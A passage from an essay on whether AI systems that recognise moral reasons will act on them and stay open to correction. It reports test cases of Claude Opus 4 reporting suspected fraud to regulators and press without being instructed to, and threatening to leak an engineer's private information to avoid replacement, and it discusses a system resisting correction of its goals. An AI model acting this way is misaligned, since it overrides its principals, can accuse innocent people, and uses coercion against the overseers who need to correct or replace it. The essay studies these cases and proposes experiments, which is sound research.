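A machine that acted on the reasons it recognised would have left the maintainer alone, but it would also act on reasons it only thought it recognised. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional drug company with evidence that someone had manipulated clinical trial data. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes how the model, without being instructed to, reported the matter to the US drug regulator, the financial regulator and a newsroom. Many people would be grateful for this if the data really were false, but if the model had misread a spreadsheet, it would have publicly accused innocent people before anyone could check.

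Dung's football argument applies to moral goals as much as to bad ones. A system that wanted above all to protect patients would have an instrumental reason to resist becoming a system that didn't. That is welcome if its idea of protecting patients is sound. If it thinks that protecting them means overruling every dangerous refusal, it has the same reason to resist the nurse who tries to correct it, and the more firmly its judgements govern its conduct, the harder it will be to change. (Resistance can have other sources. Opus 4 also threatened to leak an engineer's private information to avoid replacement in 84 per cent of the runs of another test, even when it had been told that the new model would have similar values, so a wish to preserve its values is a poor explanation.)

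A machine can explain its reasons and let people decide, so the choice is not only between one that simply obeys and one that acts alone. Suppose the care assistant and the staff disagree about 100 patients in a year, and the assistant is right about 60 of them. The hospital makes 60 mistakes if the assistant always gives way and 40 if it always gets its way. If it instead explains its reasons and lets the staff decide, it might persuade them in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and 10 of the 40 where it is wrong. The hospital would then make 15 + 10 = 25 mistakes.

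Different numbers could change the result. If the staff were too busy to listen, the assistant might persuade them in only 10 of the 60 cases, and it would do better acting alone. Stopping to ask also takes time that a patient with pneumonia may not have. Still, the example shows that a system can act on the reasons it sees and remain open to correction, provided that one of the reasons it acts on is that it may be wrong. Mythos 5 would have needed only enough of this openness to stop and ask whether the maintainer was part of the exercise.

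### Evidence that would settle it

The existing replays can't fully separate a reason that a model overlooks from one that it explains away or ignores. Researchers could separate these cases by giving a model long tasks in which it comes across a fact that makes it impermissible to continue. They would vary when the fact appears and how much of the task the model would have to give up. In half the runs, they would interrupt the model and ask what it ought to do, then let it continue with its answer in view. If the question alone made it stop, it had been overlooking the reason. If it answered correctly and carried on, recognising the reason was not enough to make it stop. If its answers got worse as it came closer to finishing, it was probably explaining the reason away.

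Because written reasoning can mislead, the researchers would also need to look inside the model. They could try to find an internal state that represents harm to a real person, then strengthen or suppress it during the task. If this changed what the model wrote about the harm but not what it did, the state was not guiding its actions. The tasks would also have to look like ordinary work, because how a model acts when it detects signs of a test is little evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

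A training experiment would most directly test the hope that teaching machines to weigh reasons will make them behave better. Engineers could train one copy of a model only to answer moral questions better and another only to behave better in long tasks, then test both copies on both skills. If better answers reliably led to better conduct, teaching machines to recognise reasons would be one way to make them safer. If they didn't, engineers would have to train conduct separately. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether the gap between answers and conduct closes as capability grows, as opponents of the orthogonality thesis should expect, but no result from today's models could show what a superintelligence would do.

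None of this would refute internalism, since its defenders could still say that a model which answers well but acts badly has made no real judgement. A hospital can run a simpler test without settling that dispute. It can let the care assistant begin treating a simulated patient against her will, have the patient start speaking clearly halfway through, and count how often the assistant stops the treatment.
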